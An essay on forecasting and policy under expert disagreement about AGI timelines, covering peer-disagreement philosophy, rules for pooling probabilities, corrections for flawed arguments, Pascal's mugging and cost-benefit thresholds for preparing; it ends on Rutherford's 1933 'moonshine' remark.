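A planner who can't tell whether present methods are enough for AGI, or whether AI will soon speed up its own development, still has to act on some probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of a doctor whose colleagues all find it a close call whether surgery or medication would be better for her patient. She can suspend judgment, but the patient goes without surgery while she does. In the same way, a ministry that waits for AI experts to agree has decided not to prepare yet.

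### When equals disagree

Philosophers have mostly studied disagreement between two people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Christensen's *Disagreement as Evidence* describes two friends who always split the restaurant bill and work out their shares in their heads. When their answers have differed, each friend has been right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and the other gets $45. On Christensen's view, each should be about as confident in the other's answer as in their own, because somebody has made a mistake and nothing shows who.

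Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this "equal weight view" by arguing that the alternative is absurd. If you could favour your own answer whenever you disagreed with an equal, you could count up your disagreements, assume that the other person had made most of the mistakes, and conclude that you were the better judge without checking any answers. An AGI sceptic reasons this way if he distrusts forecasters only because they expect AGI soon, and so does an enthusiast who distrusts them only because they predict 2050. Christensen discusses a principle that rules this out by requiring you to judge the other person's reliability independently of your own reasoning about the disputed question.

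Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* rejects the equal weight view, under which two equals who give a claim 50% and 10% should both move to 30%, whatever evidence they started from. In one of his examples, the evidence supports only 30%, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. They split the difference and settle on 80%. Kelly finds it implausible that compromising makes 80% reasonable. He argues that people should believe what their total evidence supports, which includes both the original evidence and each other's opinions. Christensen replies to examples of this kind that compromise is the right response to one piece of evidence, the other person's opinion, but can't undo an earlier mistake.

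Kelly's example is a useful warning about forecasters who rely mostly on one another's opinions. But his advice is hard for a planner to follow, because a planner who could tell what the evidence supports would have less need of experts. For a planner who can't resolve the main points of disagreement, the experts' opinions are most of the evidence.

Kelly also doubts that a body of evidence always supports exactly one probability. If one person gives a claim 70% and another gives it slightly less, both may be reasonable, and neither has to change their estimate. That could well be true of AGI forecasts of 20% and 25%, but it is much harder to believe of forecasts of 1% and 50%.

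Philosophers haven't settled this dispute either. Christensen estimated that opinion was about evenly divided on his own view, conciliationism, and admitted that by its standards he shouldn't be confident it was correct. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) still defends the view after years of severe criticism, including an "obituary" for it.

### Who counts as an equal?

On one definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you regard someone as your equal on a question if you think you are both equally likely to answer it correctly. How likely someone is to be right depends on their ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and bias, and a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. A planner usually knows less about AI than any of the experts, so she has to compare them with each other rather than with herself. Elga says he has no substantive answer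 to how to rate an adviser, because the answer varies so much between fields.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five kinds of evidence that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a novice could use to judge between experts who disagree: the experts' arguments for their own views and against their rivals', the agreement of other experts, credentials and other assessments of expertise, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

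None of these kinds of evidence clearly shows which experts are right about AGI. A novice can notice whether Erdil answers Lifland's best points, but may not be able to judge the answers. Each of them has other experts who agree with him. Credentials show that someone understands AI or is good at forecasting, but seldom both. Company leaders have money at stake, and well-known critics have reputations to protect. Some forecasters have track records on short-range questions, but nobody has shown that these records predict accuracy about AGI.

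The encyclopedia compares not knowing which expert is better to not knowing which of two people is heavier. The two people almost certainly don't weigh the same, but if you can't tell who weighs more, you should act much as if they did weigh the same. A planner can therefore give several experts roughly equal weight without believing that they are equally good.

A planner doesn't have to include every expert. Elga would defer to a weather forecaster who was confident of snow, but not to one who was confident that it would rain eggplants. If she dismissed AGI by 2031 as equally crazy, though, the planner would be relying on her own judgment in a field where she has good reason to doubt it. The pooled answer from thousands of published AI researchers was a 20% chance of high-level machine intelligence by that year.

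### Combining 50%, 10% and 1%

Suppose that three experts, whom a planner trusts equally, give AGI a 50%, a 10% and a 1% chance of arriving by a certain date. The simplest way to pool their forecasts is to take the plain average:

$$\frac{0.50+0.10+0.01}{3}\approx 0.203.$$

Another way is to average the odds, using a geometric mean. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the three forecasts become odds of 1, 1/9 and 1/99. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, and the planner then converts the result back into a probability:

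$$\sqrt[3]{1\times\tfrac{1}{9}\times\tfrac{1}{99}}\approx 0.104, \qquad \frac{0.104}{1+0.104}\approx 0.094.$$

The plain average of these forecasts is 20.3%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 9.4%. The plain average depends on differences in percentage points, so the 50% forecast dominates it, and lowering the lowest forecast from 1% to 0.01% barely changes it. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so the same change greatly reduces the result, because it divides that forecast's odds by about a hundred.

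| Forecasts | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 10%, 1% | 20.3% | 9.4% |
| 50%, 10%, 0.01% | 20.0% | 2.2% |
| 99.99%, 10%, 1% | 37.0% | 69.1% |
| 50%, 10%, 1%, and five more people who copy the 1% | 8.3% | 2.4% |
| 50%, 10%, 1%, and five more people who copy the 50% | 38.9% | 30.0% |

The geometric mean gives great influence to whoever is most certain, in either direction, so it doesn't always favour sceptics, as the third row shows. A single forecast of zero makes the result zero, which is a problem with AGI surveys because many respondents answer 0%.

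The plain average is the right rule if one of the three experts has the correct probability and the planner has no idea which. Each expert then has a one-in-three chance of being right, so each estimate gets equal weight. The geometric mean of the odds makes more sense if all three are estimating the same number and each is equally likely to have set the odds too high or too low by a given factor, because the errors then tend to cancel.

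Another advantage of the geometric mean of the odds is that it gives the same result whether the planner pools the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a test result is four times as likely if AGI is coming by the date as if it isn't, and all three experts accept this. Their forecasts rise to 80%, 30.8% and 3.9%. The geometric mean gives 29.4% in either order. The plain average gives 38.2% if the experts update first, but 50.5% if she averages first and then updates. She can remove this inconsistency by also giving more weight to the experts whose original forecasts implied a higher probability of the test result, which raises the average of the updated forecasts to 50.5%.

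The plain average of the experts' probabilities seems the better starting point for AGI because much of the disagreement is about cruxes, such as whether present methods are enough. If they are, the experts who say so may be roughly right and the others badly wrong. The geometric mean of the odds, which is halfway between two experts' estimates in log-odds, may then match nobody's view of the world. It suits experts who agree on the cruxes and differ only in how they turn their shared view into a number.

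Neither rule accounts for experts copying one another. In the table, the five additional people bring no new evidence, yet they move the plain average anywhere from 8.3% to 38.9%. In Christensen's example, 117 people reject a claim that four accept. If the 117 reached their view independently, the four should probably reconsider, but they have far less reason to if 116 of them took the word of the other one.

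Independent agreement can also justify more confidence than either rule allows. In another of Christensen's examples, a doctor is 97% confident in a drug dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague has separately reached 96%. He should become more than 97% confident, but both pooling rules would give a figure below 97%. AI experts share most of their evidence, so a planner should rarely treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

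Selection causes a similar problem. People who think near-term AGI is absurd seldom publish a probability, so published forecasts will tend to be too early as a group. A survey of conference authors may miss researchers at frontier companies and be too late. Pooling can't correct for opinions that nobody collected, but a planner can pool the forecasts within each group before pooling the groups, so that a survey of thousands doesn't outweigh all the other groups. 80,000 Hours does something like this informally by giving some weight to all five groups it reviews. It concludes that experts see AGI before 2030 as a realistic possibility, though many think it will take much longer.

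### The chance that the argument is wrong

An expert's probability usually depends on an argument, and the argument may be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let *s* be the chance that the argument is sound, *p* the chance of the event if it is, and *f* the chance of the event if it isn't. The total chance is then

$$s\,p+(1-s)\,f.$$

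Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

Their main examples come from particle physics. Before a collider called RHIC started running in New York, physicists calculated that the chance of it destroying the Earth by creating "strange matter" was below two in a billion a year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. RHIC had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions,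 but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. The corrected estimate was even lower, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

Arguments can fail in their theory, their model or their calculations. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the theory of his time didn't include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction. AGI forecasts have had similar problems. Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress was a weak point in her model, and the AI Futures Project drew a curve incorrectly.

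To apply the formula to AGI, take a sceptic whose argument implies a 1% chance by some date. A planner thinks the argument is 80% likely to be sound, and would put the chance at 20% if it weren't. Her total is

$$0.8\times 0.01+0.2\times 0.20=0.048,$$

or 4.8%, almost five times the sceptic's figure. Now take an optimist whose argument implies 90%. The planner thinks this one is 70% likely to be sound, and would put the chance at 10% otherwise:

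$$0.7\times 0.90+0.3\times 0.10=0.66.$$

Doubt moves both forecasts away from the extremes. The optimist's falls by 24 percentage points and the sceptic's rises by only 3.8, but the sceptic's changes by a larger factor. Doubt can change even moderate forecasts a lot, because arguments about AGI are much less reliable than calculations in physics. Ord and colleagues say that correcting for a possible flaw in the argument matters little when an estimate is already moderate, because it might only turn 10% into 10.001%, but that holds when the chance of a flaw is tiny.

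The hardest number to choose is the fallback, the probability if the argument fails. In the sceptic's case, a fallback of 5% instead of 20% gives a total of 1.8%, and one of 40% gives 8.8%. The fallback shouldn't automatically be 50%, because finding a flaw in an argument against AGI doesn't make AGI as likely as not. A planner could ask what she would believe if she had never heard the argument, then adjust for what she would learn from its failure. The optimist's fallback is lower in this example because the failure of an argument for early AGI is a reason to expect a later date.

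She should also check whether the expert has already made this correction. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, for example, allows for unidentified mistakes in his team's model, so discounting it again would count those mistakes twice.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Toby Ord, one of the three researchers behind *Probing the Improbable*, applies similar caution to AGI in the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*. His argument has four premises:

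1. Very capable and well-informed people disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive.
2. To hold a narrow range of dates, you have to think it very unlikely that some of your equals see the matter more clearly than you do, although between equals this happens half the time.
3. The experts come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge.
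4. Many of the experts have broad distributions themselves.

He concludes that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He adds that combining the distributions that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023 would be a reasonable option. That means taking the unweighted average of their probabilities for each year.

The first premise is well supported, even though differing definitions explain part of the spread. The second is the equal weight view applied to dates, so anyone who accepts Kelly's objections can resist it. The third supports the second because it gives even an expert reason to doubt that she has seen all the relevant evidence.

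The fourth premise doesn't depend on the philosophy of disagreement. A planner who ignored everyone except Kokotajlo would still have a range of more than twenty years. She would get a narrow range only by following one of the few people who are nearly certain.

Two people can both have broad timelines and still give very different answers about the next five years. One could spread her belief from 2028 to 2060 and the other from 2035 to 2130. Ord's suggested combination also depends on whose forecasts it includes. If the planner added LEAP's median expert to his three, the average would probably move later.

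A broad distribution also doesn't justify choosing whichever date one likes. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't erupt, because experts consider that outcome credible too. He is ignoring the probability they gave him and treating 20% as zero.

### An aeroplane that might explode

80,000 Hours argues that if 30% of experts say your aeroplane is going to explode and 70% say it won't, you should act as if there is a significant risk, rather than do nothing because there is no consensus. If each expert is certain and you can't tell who is right, the plain average of their probabilities gives a 30% chance of an explosion.

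AI experts seldom divide so neatly into yes and no. If 30% of the aircraft engineers gave a 10% chance of an explosion and the rest gave none, the average would be only 3%. The comparison is also persuasive partly because a passenger can easily take another flight, which is a reason not to board but doesn't change the probability of an explosion. Still, it shows that a minority of well-informed people can be enough to make zero the wrong estimate.

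Engineers have better data about aircraft than AI experts have about AGI, but risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgments. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point when answering an objection about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after engineers had warned NASA against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, though they could study earlier shuttle flights, and nobody can study an earlier AGI. This weaker evidence is a reason to hold any AGI estimate loosely, including a low one.

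Some experts are better placed than others, so counting heads can mislead. But unequal trust makes less difference than one might expect. Suppose a planner trusts a 1% forecaster nine times as much as a 50% forecaster. The weighted average is

$$0.9\times 0.01+0.1\times 0.50=0.059.$$

To bring it down to 2%, she would have to be about 98% sure that the 1% forecaster was the one to follow. Goldman's five kinds of evidence don't justify nearly that much confidence.

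A wide spread can also come from people who don't know the evidence. Suppose five well-informed experts say 2%, and five others say 50% because they have no idea. The average is 26%, but the planner should believe something close to 2%. Averaging in uninformed guesses could also hide a well-supported high forecast. Answers to the AI Impacts surveys shifted with the wording, so some respondents may have been guessing in this way. A planner should give less weight to people who haven't studied the question. That won't remove most of the disagreement, because Kokotajlo and Erdil have both studied it for years and still differ greatly.

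### Can one good argument justify near-certainty?

Sometimes it is reasonable to hold firm. Christensen changes the restaurant example so that you work out the bill on paper, check it in several ways with a calculator, and get $43 every time. Your friend, who also seems to have used a calculator, says she keeps getting $45. Many people think you should hardly change your mind. Christensen explains why without assuming that your answer is right. Two clear-headed people almost never disagree after checks like these, so one of you is probably joking or confused, and you can rule that out more easily for yourself than for her.

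This explanation doesn't apply to AGI forecasts, because careful people disagree about them all the time. High initial confidence doesn't always justify dismissing someone who disagrees, either. In an example from Christensen, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you are nearly certain that your friend's ticket has lost a million-ticket lottery. If she checks it and says she has won, you shouldn't conclude that she made a mistake.

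In *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, Bouchard (2025) argues that AGI almost certainly won't arrive by the end of 2032, and puts the chance that it will at well below 1 in 1,000, perhaps below 1 in 10,000. Bouchard attributes any temptation to give a more cautious number to a wish to stay close to other forecasters' estimates, and complains that many people who are confident of near-term AGI don't know that most experts disagree with them.

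Bouchard's central claim is that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system, needed 60,000 years of simulated play to reach the top level of the computer game StarCraft II. Even on assumptions that greatly overstate how long people practise, that is more than 2,500 times as much as a human professional needs. Bouchard gives five reasons why more data and computing power can't close the gap:

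- Expanding reinforcement learning as much again as companies already have would, by Ord's calculation, take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.
- AI can't learn from video in the way it learns from text.
- Many skills, such as psychotherapy, have no large collection of examples to learn from.
- Real work keeps changing, so a worker has to adapt after seeing very little data.
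- Language models generalise poorly even where text is plentiful, and had not produced one correct new idea in any academic field.

The formula from *Probing the Improbable* shows how sure one would have to be of this case. Suppose AGI by 2032 would have a 20% chance if the case failed. To reach a total of 1 in 10,000, the chance of failure could be no more than

$$\frac{0.0001}{0.20}=0.0005,$$

or 1 in 2,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Bouchard's forecast about an unsolved research problem would have to be more reliable than a typical published paper.

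Bouchard could answer that the case rests on five reasons, not one. Suppose each reason was 80% likely to be sound, was enough on its own to rule out AGI by 2032, and would fail independently of the others. The chance of all five failing would be about 1 in 3,000. If the chance of AGI in that event were again 20%, the overall chance would be about 1 in 16,000. Physicists used this approach to show why black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. They argued first that the black holes would evaporate, then that any that didn't would be unable to lose their electric charge, and finally that old stars would not have survived if dangerous ones could form. Ord and colleagues think the combination is much stronger than any one of these arguments, though they still wanted further checks.

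Bouchard's reasons are not independent in this way. Most of them depend on AI continuing to need vast amounts of data, so one new method that learned quickly could undermine several of them at once. Bouchard accepts that researchers might find such a method soon and says only that there is no particular reason to expect it. That supports a low probability, but not 1 in 10,000. Bouchard also says in a footnote that it would be fine to have "no idea" when AGI will come, but someone with no idea can't be 99.99% sure that it won't come by 2032.

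Two results from 2026 also bear on Bouchard's case. If OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem holds up, language models have produced at least one correct new idea. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that AI can adapt to unfamiliar puzzles, though not that it can keep up with a changing job. The rest of the case could still be right, but anyone who had put the chance of it being wrong at only 1 in 2,000 now has reason to raise that figure.

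## What it costs to dismiss a possibility

Thinking AGI unlikely is different from planning as if it were impossible. Suppose a ministry puts the chance of AGI by 2031 at 5%. It can weigh a precaution against that chance and reject it as too expensive, but if it rejects every precaution, however cheap, it is treating 5% as zero. How much it could lose by doing so depends on the forecast, what preparing would have cost, and how well the preparations would have worked.

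### When preparing pays

Let *p* be the chance that AGI arrives by some date, which a planner can get by pooling experts' forecasts. *L* is the average loss if it arrives and nobody has prepared, *C* is the cost of preparing, and *r* is the share of the loss that preparation removes. Without preparation, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the planner pays *C* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Preparing is better when

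$$C+p(1-r)L<pL, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{C}{rL}.$$

*L* has to be an average because AGI might do no harm. If AGI had a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 1,000 units, and otherwise caused no loss, *L* would be 100.

Suppose that preparing costs 1 unit, AGI would cause a loss of 100, and preparation would remove a tenth of that loss. Preparing is worthwhile on average if the chance of AGI is above 1/(0.1 × 100), or 10%. If the chance is 20%, preparation saves 2 units on average, so someone who dismisses AGI is 1 unit worse off than someone who prepares. If the chance is 5%, preparation saves only 0.5 units on average, so someone who dismisses AGI is 0.5 units better off. The table keeps the cost at 1 and the loss at 100, and varies the share of the loss that preparation removes.

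| Share of the loss removed | Preparing pays above | Average gain at 5% | Average gain at 20% | Average gain at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | +1.5 | +9 | +24 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.5 | +1 | +4 |
| 2% | 50% | −0.9 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1% | 100% | −0.95 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

If preparation removes 2% of the loss instead of 10%, the threshold rises from 10% to 50%. Two officials who agree that AGI has a 20% chance can therefore disagree about preparing if only one of them thinks the preparation would work. An official who puts the chance at 8% and refuses one measure might still accept a smaller one that costs 0.1 and removes 2% of the loss, since its threshold is 5%. Asking how much someone would spend on preparation is a simple way to tell a low estimate from a dismissal.

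### Five premises

The argument for preparing now for AGI within ten years has five premises:

1. The chance that it comes is not negligible.
2. If it came and nobody had prepared, the loss would be large.
3. Preparation would reduce the loss.
4. Preparation that began later would reduce it less.
5. The cost of preparing is modest, side effects included.

A critic can reject the argument by rejecting any one of these, and needn't be a sceptic about AGI to do so.

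### Does the probability mean anything?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the use of such probabilities. Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts. Nobody has comparable data or theory for human extinction by AI, so forecasters must rely on personal judgment. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers at least a hundred times lower.

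Good track records can't settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never states a figure below 1%. Showing that she did worse than one without this habit would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score.

This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that the risk of extinction is 1% and not 0.01%. It counts for much less against a 20% chance of AGI by 2031, which is too large for a floor of 1% to matter. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI milestones are easier to forecast than extinction, though they complain that AGI has no agreed definition. One of their readers replied that if nobody knows the size of the risk, it is hard to see how the two can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make things worse.

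A planner who refuses to name a probability but declines a worthwhile-looking precaution is still betting that the probability is too low to justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection is harder to answer. They hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A contested estimate may justify hiring security specialists but not forbidding a company to publish its model.

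### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a small probability by a large loss can also lead to absurd conclusions. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), an unarmed mugger stops the philosopher Blaise Pascal in an alley. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for Pascal's wallet, which Pascal values at one happy day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, against a loss of one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

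The threshold formula leads to the same bad conclusion. The cost is 1 and the amount at stake is 10<sup>18</sup>, so paying makes sense at any probability above 1 in 10<sup>18</sup>, and the probability Pascal assigns is a hundred times that. The mugger can always raise his offer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem, explains in *Pascal's Mugging* that a few symbols can describe an unimaginably large number, so the size of a promise can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Narayanan and Kapoor think some AI safety advocates reason this way, treating human extinction as an almost infinite loss, so that preventing it takes priority over everything else, however unlikely extinction is.

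One solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as Monton recommends in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, but it is hard to choose the threshold. An online *Summary* of work by the philosopher Kosonen gives two historical suggestions. The naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly a 56-year-old's chance of dying on a given day, which most people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768.

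Any such line has odd results. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who use one will make different choices depending on how the possibilities are divided up. For example, the forum essay *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* roughly estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries about an 8-in-a-million risk of serious injury. Buffon's rule would let a pedestrian ignore that risk at every crossing, but someone who crossed this way once a day for 60 years would have about a one-in-six chance of serious injury. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find serious problems both with views that give tiny probabilities little weight and with views that let them dominate.

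A planner doesn't need to solve this puzzle to decide about AGI. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* argues that the worry doesn't apply to risks of one in a million or more, because people routinely and sensibly guard against them. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet pilots plan for an engine failure before every take-off. Nearly all forecasts for AGI in the next ten years are far above one in a million, and even Bouchard's 1 in 10,000 is a hundred times that. At 1 in 10,000, a measure that removed a tenth of the loss would be worthwhile only if the loss were more than 100,000 times the cost. A planner who thinks the loss is smaller than that can reject the measure by ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, without a special rule about tiny probabilities.

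The worry can return when one person's contribution is tiny. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint of beer and relies on realistic estimates of how slightly an everyday act might affect humanity's future. In such cases, the relevant probability is the chance that the contribution makes a difference. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving and a measure would then have a one-in-ten chance of averting the loss, the measure has a 2% chance of making a difference. For that to fall below one in a million, the measure's chance of averting the loss would have to be less than 1 in 200,000. A small donor's contribution might have odds that low, but a government department's seldom does.

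One commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* accepted the one-in-a-million threshold, but added that even smaller probabilities deserve attention if they rest on solid evidence, as estimates of asteroid impacts do. On this view, we should distrust only probabilities that are both extremely small and little more than guesses. AGI forecasts rest on much weaker evidence than the figures for jet engines, but the probabilities aren't extremely small, so this isn't a reason to dismiss them. The essay's author replied that when evidence is weak, one should lower the estimate and then act on the lower number. That seems right, unless the planner already lowered the estimate when combining the experts' forecasts.

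### How large a loss, and how much can anyone prevent?

Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology can accept that AGI might come soon and still deny that being unprepared would be very harmful. If organisations take years to adopt a new system, they can deal with most of its problems as they appear. This argument is reasonable for jobs but weaker for attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything.

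It is less certain that preparation would help. Sarma and colleagues warn that under the shortest timelines, many of the measures they recommend would not be ready. When estimating how much a measure would help, a planner should therefore leave out the chance that AGI arrives before the measure is finished. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and a 30% chance by the end of 2036. For a measure that takes until 2030 to complete, she should count only the 20% chance that AGI arrives between those dates.

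Some precautions could also make matters worse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation could do so. This means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on releasing models for anyone to download. If most applications rely on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. If the protection depends on secrecy, a single leak ends it. And if only a few companies have powerful models, only their researchers can study them closely for dangers.

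A harmful precaution has a negative *r* in the formula. Suppose it costs 1 unit and makes the loss 2% worse. Its average cost is 1.4 units at a 20% chance of AGI and 2 units at 50%. A higher probability of AGI therefore weakens the case for it, so enormous stakes can't justify a measure until someone has shown that it helps.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to limit harm and keep functioning after a shock. Against biological weapons, this would include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI. Against cyberattacks, it would include paying experts to find weaknesses in the software of hospitals, schools and power grids. They think many of these measures would be useful whatever AI turns out to be.

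But they also favour open model releases and more competition between developers, and they admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. So the effect of some of their own measures also depends on the forecast. They accept that nonproliferation could give defenders time to prepare by delaying access, though they estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. A few months could still help a lot if defenders used them well.

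### Can it wait?

The same formula applies to the mayor in Ord's example, who ignored a 20% chance that the volcano beside his town would erupt. If an evacuation plan costs 1 unit, an unprepared eruption causes a loss of 100, and the plan would prevent 90% of that loss, then the plan is worth making at any probability above about 1.1%. At 20%, failing to plan leaves the town 17 units worse off on average. Waiting until he was sure would be no wiser, because he might not be sure until lava was coming down the hill.

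Ord thinks the same about AI. In the Forethought essay he argues that the uncertainty is unlikely to clear up before the events themselves, when only the bluntest responses will be left. But the volcano comparison makes preparing for AGI look easier than it is. Nobody has tested a plan for AGI, whereas people know how to evacuate a town, and volcanoes often give physical warning signs before they erupt.

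Waiting does have one advantage, which is that a planner may learn something. Take the earlier example, with a 20% chance of AGI, where preparing now gains 1 unit on average. Suppose that in two years' time she will learn either that the chance is really 50% or that it is practically zero. The first result must be 40% likely for the average to be 20%. If she waits, she pays for preparation only if the chance turns out to be 50%. Her expected gain from waiting is

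$$0.4\times(0.5\times r_{\text{late}}\times 100-1),$$

where *r*<sub>late</sub> is the share of the loss that late preparation removes. This exceeds 1 if *r*<sub>late</sub> is more than 7%. Waiting is therefore better if late preparation would be at least about 70% as effective as preparation now, and if the evidence really will be that clear. Ord doubts that it will be.

Some measures lose their value faster than others when delayed. Support for workers can begin after job losses are observed, but Sarma and colleagues point out that governments need years to set up retraining programmes and pass the necessary laws. Security measures need to be in place before any harm is observed. Plans that depend on technical details may be better left until later. As Ord notes, nobody had built a large language model nine years ago, so a detailed safety manual written then would mostly cover different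 kinds of system.

### Is the cost modest?

The usual argument about timing is that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, dangerous systems could go into use without safeguards, whereas if it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s has merely hired experts and built testing facilities early. Sarma and colleagues give this argument and then the case against it. Money and staff assigned to AGI aren't available for present problems. Badly designed rules may protect the large companies they were meant to restrain, because those companies can afford to comply more easily than new ones can. Rules may also hinder people who use AI for defence, and nobody can count the research that rules discourage.

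Kapoor and Narayanan offer encryption as a precedent. The US government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their communications. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a guaranteed way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, the biggest loss would have been businesses that never opened, a loss no official would have seen.

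The precedent shows that a precaution can be very expensive, but not that most are. A team that tests new models costs only its salaries and equipment. A law that forbids anyone to publish a capable model could end a whole line of research, and it restricts people who have done nothing wrong. The asymmetry argument is strong for the team and much weaker for the law. Sarma and colleagues add that the argument, taken to extremes, could justify almost any safety spending, because advocates can always point to a possible catastrophe. Each measure therefore needs its own estimate of cost and effect.

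### Ruling out a late arrival

People can also dismiss the possibility that AGI comes late or never. Someone who is 95% sure that it will arrive by 2030 still leaves a 5% chance that it won't, and the same formula applies. Suppose she considers ending her pension contributions because she expects AGI to make money irrelevant. If continuing them costs 1 unit, reaching old age without savings costs 100, and the contributions would prevent half of that loss, she should keep contributing unless the chance of needing them is below 2%.

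Long projects raise a similar problem. A book takes about five years to plan, publish and become influential. Given his one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time, Ord expects the risk of being too late to remove only a fifth of the book's value. In general, suppose that a long project would be worth *V* if AGI didn't come first and nothing if it did, while a quicker one would be worth *W* in either case. The long project is better unless

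$$p>1-\frac{W}{V},$$

where *p* is the chance that AGI comes first. If the long project is worth twice as much, she should drop it only if that chance is above 50%. Kokotajlo could reasonably drop a five-year project of this kind, and Ord could not.

Ord thinks people who work on AI safety are underrating projects that take five years or more, such as doctorates, new organisations and new research fields. His example is Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. After 17 years it had more than 10,000 members. In favour of quick work, he says AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, so each person can do more now. On balance, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best option about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

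Investors and companies face a larger version of the same risk. If AGI doesn't arrive until 2045, a firm that borrowed to build data centres only AGI could fill may fail before then. Ord imagines that by 2035 a burst bubble might have removed today's leading AI companies, and that US export controls on chips might have backfired by giving China more than a decade, and a strong incentive, to build its own chip industry. A measure that looks sensible if AGI comes in 2028 could leave its backers worse off if AGI comes in 2035.

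Rules written in a hurry can last a long time too. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation tends to freeze the categories that exist when lawmakers write it. For example, a law might call all uses of AI in insurance "high risk", although one system decides claims and another only reads scanned forms. They also give an example of regulation helping. When the US aviation authority set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly.

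Those who warn of near-term AGI also risk their credibility. If many years pass without it, the public may stop believing them about real dangers, and they may have little influence when AGI does approach. Ord advises them to avoid claims that would discredit their position if AGI came late. He thinks the world as a whole prepares too little for AGI to arrive early, while the people most worried about AI may be preparing too little for it to arrive late.

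### Rutherford's "moonshine"

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, spoke to the British Association in Leicester. *The Times* reported the next morning that he had said anyone who looked for a source of power in transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good evidence from his own laboratory, where John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei the year before by firing protons at them. Each split released much more energy than the proton had carried. But nuclei repel protons, so nearly all the protons missed, and the apparatus used far more energy than it produced.

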